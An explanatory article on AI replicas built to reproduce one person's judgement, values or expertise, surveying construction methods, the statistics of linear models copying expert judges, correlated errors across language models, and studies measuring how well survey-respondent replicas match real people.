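# AI agents built to reproduce one person's values, judgement or expertise

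## What a digital replica of a person's judgement is and how one is built

A digital replica of a person's judgement is an AI system built to answer, advise or decide as that person would. Its builders use material the person has left behind or handed over, such as books, emails, interviews, records of past decisions and answers to a questionnaire. Most recent replicas run on a large language model, a program that has been trained on huge amounts of text and writes a reply to any text it receives. Researchers and companies have made or proposed replicas of doctors, patients, chief executives, investors, office workers and authors, under names such as "clone", "twin" and "digital mind".

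The idea predates current chatbots. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) described programs trained on individual chess players' recorded games to choose the moves those players would probably make. They defined a "mimetic model" as an algorithm trained on one individual's data that can simulate that individual's behaviour in new situations. Unlike a deepfake, which is a fixed, faked image or recording of a real person, a mimetic model can respond to positions or questions that the person never encountered.

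American lawmakers use "digital replica" more narrowly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as a realistic copy of someone's voice or appearance, and advises against including artistic style in new legislation for now. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill that reached the Senate calendar in June 2026, also covers only voice and visual likeness. A text-only chatbot that gives a doctor's opinions falls outside that definition, however closely it matches them.

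### Likeness, expertise and values

Irene, an invented manager, controls spending at a firm that makes pumps. A video avatar with her face and voice copies her likeness. A system copies her expertise if it reads a supplier's accounts and flags the weak points she would flag. Her values are what she prefers when aims conflict, such as whether she would pay 5% more to a supplier that is less likely to fail.

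One of these can easily be present without the others. An avatar can read out a script that Irene would have hated. A colleague with the same training can read the accounts as well as she does and still choose the cheaper supplier. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures of earlier persona systems to mixing up factual knowledge, judgement and tone.

Four parties have a stake in a replica. The source person, here Irene, is the one whose judgement it is meant to reproduce. The builder makes it, and the deployer, here Irene's employer, puts it to use. An affected person relies on its output or bears the consequences of a decision it influences, like an engineer whose order the replica refuses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues drew nearly the same division, into target, creator, operator and interactor, but their interactor deals with the model directly. An affected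 person need not do so. For example, a supplier that loses the order may never learn that the replica existed.

One person can hold several of these roles, as Irene would if she built a replica of herself to clear her inbox. She could also be only the source person, if someone else built the replica without her knowledge or meaningful consent. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) calls such a replica a "shadow twin".

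### One spending rule and five ways to copy it

Irene's written policy lets team leaders spend up to $10,000 without asking her. In practice, she sends back even smaller orders when the supplier wants payment in advance, because years ago a supplier went bankrupt while holding the firm's deposit. She has never written this reason down and might not think to mention it.

If an engineer wanted to buy an $8,000 part from a new supplier and pay in advance, Irene would refuse. She would agree if a bank guaranteed the deposit, because then the firm could not lose the money. A replica needs to include her habit to predict the refusal, and also her reason to predict that a guarantee would change her answer.

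An old method is to interview the person and write down rules. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at the engineering company Siemens, where users of a simulation program struggled to choose good charts. The team interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. They turned advice with a clear if-then form, such as checking first whether the results have settled down, into program code, and put advice that relied on design judgement into the language model's instructions. Neither part worked well enough alone. Evaluators scored the combined system's output at 2.60 out of 3 on average, against 0.85 for a language model that could only look up reference material. These scores measure the quality of the output, not how well it agreed with the two experts' choices. An interview also captures only what people can put into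 words. Irene would probably state the $10,000 limit, and code that applied only that limit would let the $8,000 order through.

Interviews can leave out part of what experts do, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to pupils' mistakes and condensed the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead had the language model GPT-4o write a guide from 320 tutoring conversations that included the experts' actual replies. Novices who studied GPT-4o's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores, on a ten-point scale, than novices who studied the interview guide. The clearest gain was in warmth. The interview guide listed encouragement as one option among ten, while GPT-4o's guide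 devoted two steps to it.

GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, and it did about as well as the interview guide, which suggests that the interviews brought out little that the model lacked. These results call for caution because GPT-4o also did the main grading, and the guides pool the habits of many tutors instead of copying one. Still, the same approach applied to several hundred of Irene's decisions could well turn up "refuses payment in advance", a rule she never stated, but it would not turn up the bankruptcy. The replica would then refuse the guaranteed order as well, unless her past decisions included one like it.

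A simpler method is to give the model a description of the person in a prompt before each question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares several such prompts, ranging from a few background facts about a survey respondent to a summary of that respondent's earlier answers. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) built replicas of public figures and checked them against interviews held back for the test. Their shortest prompt was just an instruction to speak as the named person, and adding a short Wikipedia biography barely changed the results.

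Giving the model just a person's name can work only if that person appears in its training text, and Irene does not. If the prompt instead describes an experienced, cautious manager, the model will imitate that type of manager rather than Irene. Such a manager might demand three quotes for the $8,000 part or might approve it without question.

In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) observed this with well-known experts. The test had 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken publicly. When an AI agent (a model that can also use software and carry out tasks) was given a profile written from the language model's own memory, it named the wrong position on three or four questions. Without a profile, it never named a wrong position because it declined to answer instead. The sample is small, but all four AI graders found the same pattern.

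Retrieval adds the person's own documents. The builder stores Irene's emails and memos, and a search program picks the passages closest to each new question and gives them to the model with the question. When Li and colleagues supplied the 100 most relevant past answers this way, the share of replies that contradicted known facts about the person fell from 19.9% to 14.9% by one AI judge's count. Two other judges also found a fall, of different sizes. For Irene, the search might find an email in which she turned down a prepaid order with the words "not on these terms", and the replica would then correctly refuse the $8,000 part.

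But the email contains no reason, so the replica probably gets the guaranteed order wrong. The technical report *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, lists "why a judgment is reasonable" among the things that routine work records often leave out. If the search finds no similar email, the replica has only the written policy.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the person's text, which adjusts the numerical weights that produce its replies. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning mainly reproduced the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while retrieval was better at reproducing opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best, but friends still picked out the volunteer's real replies more often than any imitation.

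Li and colleagues found a similar split. They compared small models fine-tuned on one public figure's interviews with the same model shown 100 of that figure's past answers. Fine-tuning brought the apparent personality closer to the real one, but contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. They conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone communicates but not what that person knows. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the fine-tuned models also scored higher on multiple-choice questions about the person (79.0% against 75.4%). A replica fine-tuned on Irene's emails would probably refuse orders in her clipped tone, but it is much less certain which orders it would refuse, and she could not find the rule by inspecting the model's weights.

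She could read an agent skill, which is a folder of written instructions and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) traces the format to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published it as an open specification. A skill based on one person contains only what the other methods have gathered, so it starts with the same gaps. But Irene can look through the folder and, if she notices that it has nothing on payment in advance, add both the habit and the reason. Her additions help only if the agent opens the folder, and in one of Kassis's tests it did so unprompted in just 5 of 16 runs.

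Kassis built skills for an AI agent from the public work of four experts, and asked separately whether each skill gave the agent access to the expert's knowledge, a recognisable persona, or the expert's judgement.

The agent reproduced the source knowledge, answering all 20 obscure questions, compared with at most 10 without the source material. This is unsurprising because the questions came from the same pages as the skills, and a plain keyword search over those pages answered 15 to 17. AI judges could recognise the persona in short answers, but no better than when the agent used a profile written from memory. The tests were inconclusive on judgement because the agent with no skill loaded already found at least 95% of the problems planted in a set of engineering tasks, leaving almost no room for improvement. Kassis also points out that a skill drawn from public sources cannot contain what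 an expert has learned from practice and never published. Irene's lost deposit is a small example of that.

### Predicting, advising and acting

How much a missing reason matters depends on how people use the output. The engineer could try the order on Irene's replica before sending it to her, and would lose only a little time if the prediction were wrong. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who rehearses dozens of times with a replica of the interviewer. In both cases, the replica's predictions are meant to benefit someone other than the source person.

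A replica's predictions can influence serious decisions about a person even when the replica has no power to act. Bonagiri and colleagues describe an imaginary patient, Diego, whose mental-health clinic tries out treatments on a model of him before changing his care. If the model predicts that involving his family would help, but Diego believes it would do harm, his therapist has to choose between the two accounts.

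A replica can also advise in the person's name. Irene's team would ask it about an order and treat the answer as her view, but a person would still place the order. Or it can act in her name, approving the order and spending the money itself. Bonagiri and colleagues grade replicas by how much authority they have. A low-authority replica only makes suggestions, a medium-authority one carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority one can spend money, disclose information or commit the person to a decision. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range among "manager clone agents", from avatars that give an executive a presence in the room to delegates that attend meetings and make decisions.

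A deployer can move up this range in small steps. In another imaginary case from Bonagiri and colleagues, a designer called Maya has a replica that at first drafts her replies, but eventually attends meetings for her and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned.

### Cognitive digital twins and the gaps in proxy action

Bonagiri and colleagues call Maya's and Diego's systems cognitive digital twins. They define such a twin as a "dynamic computational representation of a specific person's cognitive states, dispositions, or processes". It takes in new data about the person and is used either to model, predict or simulate their thinking or to act as their proxy in communication and decisions. A film recommender does not qualify, because it usually models only a person's taste in films. A chatbot trained once on a dead person's letters is a borderline case because it never updates,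 but Bonagiri and colleagues would apply the same rules to it whenever people treat its output as evidence of what that person thought.

A message, commitment or decision that a replica makes in the source person's name is a proxy action. Bonagiri and colleagues find four gaps in it, which Irene's replica can illustrate:

- Source: a supplier receives "Approved, Irene" and cannot tell whether she wrote it, the replica wrote it, or an assistant wrote it with the replica's help.
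- Authorisation: Irene lets the replica approve routine orders, and it approves an $8,000 prepayment that she would have refused.
- Interpretation: the replica sends a curt refusal, and the engineer concludes that Irene has lost confidence in him.
- Liability: the supplier goes bankrupt with the money, and the software company, the employer and Irene each hold one of the others responsible.

A more faithful replica would narrow the authorisation gap, since it would turn down the prepaid order as Irene does. It would not address liability, and it could well widen the source and interpretation gaps, because people more readily mistake a good imitation for the real person's endorsement. Bonagiri and colleagues also point out this risk.

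They would nonetheless permit delegation within set limits. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, allow less. Their "twin agent" represents an absent colleague's knowledge, perspective and way of reasoning to people at work, but it should never impersonate the colleague or take actions on their behalf. Engineers want the digital twin of a machine to match the machine as closely as possible, whereas Andersson and Elmqvist consider it a failure if a twin agent passes for the person. Under this design, Irene's replica could show the engineer that she turned down a prepaid order in March, with the email attached, but it could not approve the new one. Irene would still have to decide, so much of the time saved would be lost.

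The design also leaves open how far the engineer should trust the replica's output. Andersson and Elmqvist list three possible explanations for a doubtful answer. The replica's picture of Irene may be incomplete, the engineer may not know what Irene really thinks, or the language model may have made an error, such as inventing a fact. They argue that a colleague cannot tell these apart, and so cannot learn when the replica is likely to be wrong. Their view comes from designing a simulated workplace, not from an experiment. It seems too strong for an office, where the engineer can ask Irene on Monday. The argument is much stronger when the source person is dead, unconscious or unaware that the replica exists.

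## Statistical copies of expert judges and how a copied error spreads

When Irene's replica disagrees with her, the replica may be right, even though it was built to copy her. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted short formulas to the judgements of clinical psychologists, and most of the formulas were more accurate at diagnosing patients than the psychologists they copied.

### Clinicians and the formulas that copied them

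The task was to distinguish psychotic patients, who had lost contact with reality, from neurotic patients, who were disturbed but still in contact with it. Goldberg reused data on 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gave 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinicians of varying experience used these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

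Goldberg then ran a linear regression for each clinician. It found a weight for each of the 11 scores so that their weighted sum came as close as possible to that clinician's ratings. The regression did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so each formula was based only on one clinician's ratings.

Goldberg afterwards used the diagnoses to measure accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

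The result is more striking because clinicians at the time believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent. But neither side did well, since a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46.

### Why a copy can beat its source

The explanation comes from the "lens model", a way of describing how people judge something they cannot see from cues that they can, such as questionnaire scores. Its central equation is:

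r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All the symbols are correlations:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes.
- Re measures how predictable the outcomes are. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that predicts them best.
- Rs measures how predictable the judge is. It is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of the cues that reproduces them best.
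- G measures how well the judge's weights suit the task. It is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
- C measures useful knowledge outside the formula. It is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgements.

Suppose Irene rates suppliers by how likely they are to go bankrupt, with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. If a formula fitted to her ratings replaces her, Rs becomes 1, because a formula always produces the same rating from the same numbers. The last term is still zero, so accuracy rises to G × Re = 0.54.

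The formula does better because it removes Irene's noise, the scatter between judgements that should be the same. She might rate a supplier more harshly when she is tired or has just read the file of a very strong one. Over several hundred ratings, the regression averages most of this out. But it keeps her bias, the errors she makes consistently in one direction. If she distrusts young companies more than their record justifies, the regression will measure that distrust and apply it to every supplier. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a simulation will copy misconceptions its judges share.

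These studies also cannot detect a bias that shifts every rating by the same amount. If Irene rated every supplier 10 points too low, her correlation with the outcomes would not change. This would do no harm if she only needed to rank the suppliers, but if she refused everyone below a fixed score, she and her formula would both refuse too many.

Irene can also beat the formula when she notices something it leaves out, such as a supplier's director who keeps avoiding a question about debts on the phone. C then rises above zero, and the last term of the equation adds to her accuracy. In the example, she matches the formula at C = 0.225 and beats it by 0.58 to 0.54 at C = 0.3.

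Goldberg's clinicians did have some knowledge of this kind. Their averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.07 and the extra knowledge raised it by a little under 0.05, so the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

### How much expertise the formula contains

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same effect in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. A formula copying the committee reached 0.25, using only test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. Dawes at first believed that such a formula keeps an expert's wisdom and removes the errors the expert makes on bad days.

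In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation with the words "I was wrong". For each of several tasks, an assistant had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the average accuracy of each method.

| Who judged what | Judges | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
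|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinicians, psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 Illinois students, other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon students, the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee, later staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights roughly matched the copies in the first two tasks and clearly beat them in the other two. Equal weights beat the copies in all four. So almost any weighted sum seems to do well on such tasks if it includes the right cues and counts each in the right direction. The committee's figures are unreliable because they cover only 23 of the 111 students and only applicants the committee had admitted, but the other rows show the same pattern.

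Dawes concluded in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that experts are good at choosing which information to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he cited, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. A regression on the features the doctors noted predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' own overall ratings of severity did not.

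If a formula with random weights predicts as well as a copy of Irene does, the copy's accuracy is no evidence that it captured anything particular to her, because the random formula isn't modelled on anyone. A deployer who wants her judgement, and not just good predictions, has to measure separately how closely the copy's judgements match hers.

### Where the copies lose

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the people and 0.64 for formulas copying them. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. The 0.64 is probably slightly too high, because it was calculated by multiplying G by Re rather than by testing each formula on new cases.

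The formulas' lead was smaller when the judges had more expertise, and when they had to work out the cues themselves instead of reading them from a list. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. The equation predicts this if experts know useful things that the researchers left out of the formula.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which the judges could learn from feedback. Copies outperformed the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. But the gain was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data. The expert figure is more relevant because people mostly want replicas of experts. Copies did worse than insurance managers at predicting which salesmen would succeed, and worse than polygraph examiners at judging whether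 people were lying. They did as well as weather forecasters.

The builder's choices can also decide whether a formula beats the expert it copies. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas copying them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and refitted the formulas to the same judgements. This time, 72% of the formulas beat the officer they copied.

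### How one copied error reaches many decisions

Even if each copy is slightly more accurate than its source, many copies can do worse than a group of people. One reason is that the copies make the same errors, so averaging their answers does little to reduce those errors.

Suppose ten experts each estimate the chance that a supplier will fail, and each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of their average is

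σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one expert's error, n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If the experts err independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the average falls from 10 to 3.2. If ρ is 0.9, as it might be for ten similar replicas, it falls only to 9.5. Adding more replicas hardly helps, because (1−ρ)/n shrinks as n grows but ρ stays where it is. A million replicas would still leave a standard deviation of about 9.5. Any constant bias that they all share would come on top of this.

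The same relation shows that a group of n judges is equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones. Ten replicas whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

A deployer who copies one person loses the benefit of pooling several people's judgements. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula copied from one clinician. A formula that copied the average did no better than the average itself. Pooling cancels people's noise and some of their individual biases, whereas a formula based on one person removes only the noise. However, pooling requires every clinician to assess every patient.

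One person's bias also does more damage when it applies to more cases. Irene might decide 200 orders a year and wrongly refuse six. If 50 firms with the same workload used her replica, the same bias would produce 300 wrong refusals a year. A young supplier that might have lost one customer could lose all 50.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated something similar in hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none, because the same quarter would get all the interviews.

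Not all of that 20% is error, since good recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants as a group can gain when firms use the same model, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers have more choice. That gain does not help an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

Errors can also grow if a replica's outputs enter the records used to update it. Bonagiri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the ways a replica can go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose Irene would refuse 20% of new suppliers, and each update sets the replica's refusal rate 2 percentage points above the rate in its records. If the records contain only her decisions, the replica refuses 22%. If nine in ten of the recorded decisions are the replica's, its refusal rate rises with each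 update and levels off at 40%. A check against the records would then find a gap of only 2 points, because most of the recorded decisions are the replica's.

Outcomes may not expose the problem either, because a supplier that never gets an order cannot show that it would have delivered. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from one table, serves it badly and gets the poor tip.

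### Shared errors between language models

Running replicas on several companies' models makes their errors somewhat more independent, but different language models still often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

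The pattern persists in newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much more their texts shrank when compressed together than when compressed separately. Pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar writing, but still agreed more than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict this agreement on their own. Two replicas that express different opinions could therefore still fail on the same questions.

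Several studies from 2026 calculate how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth when the models grade or label text:

| Study | Models or configurations | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) | 32 | about 2 |

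The nine models in the panel were all wrong together on about 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

Voting can still help, as in *SynthAVE*, where the 21-member panel outperformed each of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so that answer could easily win the vote.

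Changing the prompt does little to reduce shared errors. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt helped less than changing the family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that shared errors persist across prompt styles and also across model families. This is a concern for groups of replicas that run on one model and differ mainly in their prompts, such as committees of investor replicas. However, the panels in these studies were graders, not replicas, and giving each replica a different person's documents might reduce shared errors more than a new prompt does.

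In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

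Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, a forecasting community's predictions moved towards the models' answers, but a general movement towards the truth explained the shift. This is weak evidence that the errors haven't spread, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

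### What carries over to language-model replicas

The warning about bias applies fully to a replica that learns from Irene's decisions, because it will learn her mistakes along with everything else. It is much less certain that the replica will show the same gain in accuracy.

Goldberg's formulas were perfectly consistent by construction, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. If this variation reduced the replica's consistency from 1 to 0.7, its accuracy in the earlier example would fall from 0.54 to 0.38, below Irene's own 0.43. The builder can reduce the randomness or average several answers, but neither step guarantees the same answer to a reworded question.

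A language model also introduces errors that the source person never made, including the distortions that researchers have measured in replicas of survey respondents. Irene's replica gets some of its habits from the model's training text, whereas a clinician's formula got all its weights from the clinician. Those habits could make the replica's judgement worse than Irene's even if it were perfectly consistent.

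On the other hand, a replica built on a language model could read a supplier's letters or the notes of a phone call. Dawes points out that the early studies left out any cue that nobody could turn into a number, so reading this material could recover some of the knowledge that gave experts their advantage over formulas. This is the best reason to hope that a replica would succeed where a formula fails, but we cannot learn from the 1970 study whether it does. A fair test would have Irene, her replica and a simple weighted sum assess the same new suppliers, then compare their assessments with which suppliers later failed.

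No such test exists for Irene's values. If she pays 5% more for a reliable supplier on Monday and refuses to on Friday, she may have been inconsistent or she may have changed her mind, and no later event will show which choice was correct. A replica that always paid the 5% would be more consistent than she is, but it could be a worse copy of her.

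## How closely replicas of survey respondents match the people

People sometimes change their answers, which makes it harder to check a replica against the person it copies. If someone would answer one question in five differently two weeks later, a mismatch could be the replica's error or a change in the person. Researchers who build replicas of survey respondents therefore ask each person the same questions twice. Their studies are also the largest tests of fidelity so far, because a questionnaire makes it easy to collect thousands of answers and compare each one with the replica's.

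### Replicas built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built replicas of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, with topics ranging from childhood to views on policing, and improvised follow-up questions. To question a replica, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to predict that person's answer.

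The participants and their replicas then did the same tasks, and the participants repeated them two weeks later:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances
- a 44-item personality test, which scores people on five traits such as extraversion
- five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to give a stranger
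- five published psychology experiments

For comparison, the researchers made simpler replicas of the same people. Some were based only on the person's age, gender, race and politics, and others on a short paragraph the person wrote about themselves.

### What a score of 0.85 means

The main result was a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on the survey. Normalised accuracy is the rate at which a replica matches a person's answers, divided by the rate at which that person matches their own earlier answers. The interview replicas matched 68.85% of answers and the participants matched 81.25% of their own, a ratio of about 0.85. Almost a third of the replicas' answers differed from the person's, so the score does not mean that 85% of answers were right.

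A method that uses no information about the individual can also score well above zero. In a later analysis of 132 of the questions, Park and colleagues predicted that every participant would give the sample's most common answer. These predictions matched 57.2% of answers, while participants matched 78.8% of their own when asked again, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.73. In 2024, the replicas given only demographic facts scored 0.71.

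Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose Irene leans one way on every yes-or-no question and gives the answer she leans towards 90% of the time. She will match her own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A replica that always gave the answer she leans towards would match her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). It would score higher because it removes her noise, as Goldberg's formulas did for the clinicians. A replica that scores 1.0 could therefore still be missing some of her real opinions.

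### Results by task

In late 2026 Park and colleagues released a much-revised version of the study, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for the replicas. They dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had also asked in nearly the same words, and added replicas that received the person's other survey answers. They now report raw accuracy and people's self-agreement separately instead of as a ratio.

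| Task and measure | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey answers | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: answers matched | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality: correlation | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games: average error on a 0-to-1 scale (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The interviews clearly helped with the survey and the personality test, but full interviews were not necessary. Removing a random 80% of each interview only reduced accuracy on the survey to 67.1%.

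In the economic games, the interviews didn't help. Predicting the average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28, and none of the replicas clearly did better. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy a person's values, because dividing money with a stranger resembles Irene's trade-offs between price and reliability more than most survey questions do.

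The replicas also exaggerated the effects of the psychology experiments. Even when they were given both the interview and the survey answers, the typical effect was 4.9 times as large as in the real participants. In 2024 the researchers reported a correlation of 0.98 between the replicas' effect sizes and the participants'. They later found a mistake in one calculation, and the corrected figure for the same replicas was 0.68.

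Some of the replicas' success on the survey came from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The sample probably also makes the replicas look slightly more accurate than they are, because about 400 people who did not return for the second round were harder to predict, by about 4 percentage points. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

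### Matching a group without telling its members apart

A market researcher may only need a group's average answer, but a replica of Irene has to differ from a replica of her colleague in the same ways the two people differ. The invented example below shows how different these two goals can be. Four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and three sets of replicas predict their ratings.

| | Real rating | Same answer for all | Shuffled answers | One point too high |
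|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Group average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average error per person | | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with the real ratings | | none | 0 | 1 |

The shuffled replicas reproduce the group's distribution of answers exactly, but they are useless for predicting any one member's answer. The replicas that always answer 4 have a lower average error than the shuffled ones, although they contain no information about any individual. Only the replicas that answer one point too high rank the four people correctly, but they get the group average wrong.

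Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with those of the replicas and with the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey. The survey results came closer to the participants' overall distribution of answers than any set of replicas did. But the survey contained no information about these participants, so its most common answer to each question matched theirs only 56.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best replicas on the same questions.

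A correlation can hide the same problem, depending on how researchers calculate it. The 2024 paper reported a correlation of 0.66 for the economic games, based on comparing each person's choices across the five games with their replica's choices. If almost everyone gives more in one game than in another, a replica that follows this general pattern will score well for each person. The revised paper also compares different people within the same game, which tests whether more generous people have more generous replicas. The correlation for the GPT-4o replicas averaged only 0.09 by that measure. For personality, switching to that measure lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.48.

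### The Funhouse Mirrors study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested replicas on questions further from the data used to build them. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. Replicas running on GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions.

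The study came out in *Science Advances* in 2026. It is apparently the "new study" that Gupta (2026) covered that September in the Science News article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, so the two do not count as separate evidence.

| What the replica received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
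| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No replica, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the replica's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. By this measure, replicas given the rich personal data were not significantly more accurate than those given the 14 demographic facts, and were barely more accurate than those given no information about the person.

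The personal data improved the correlation, so it helped the replicas tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, the replicas would correctly predict which of two people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

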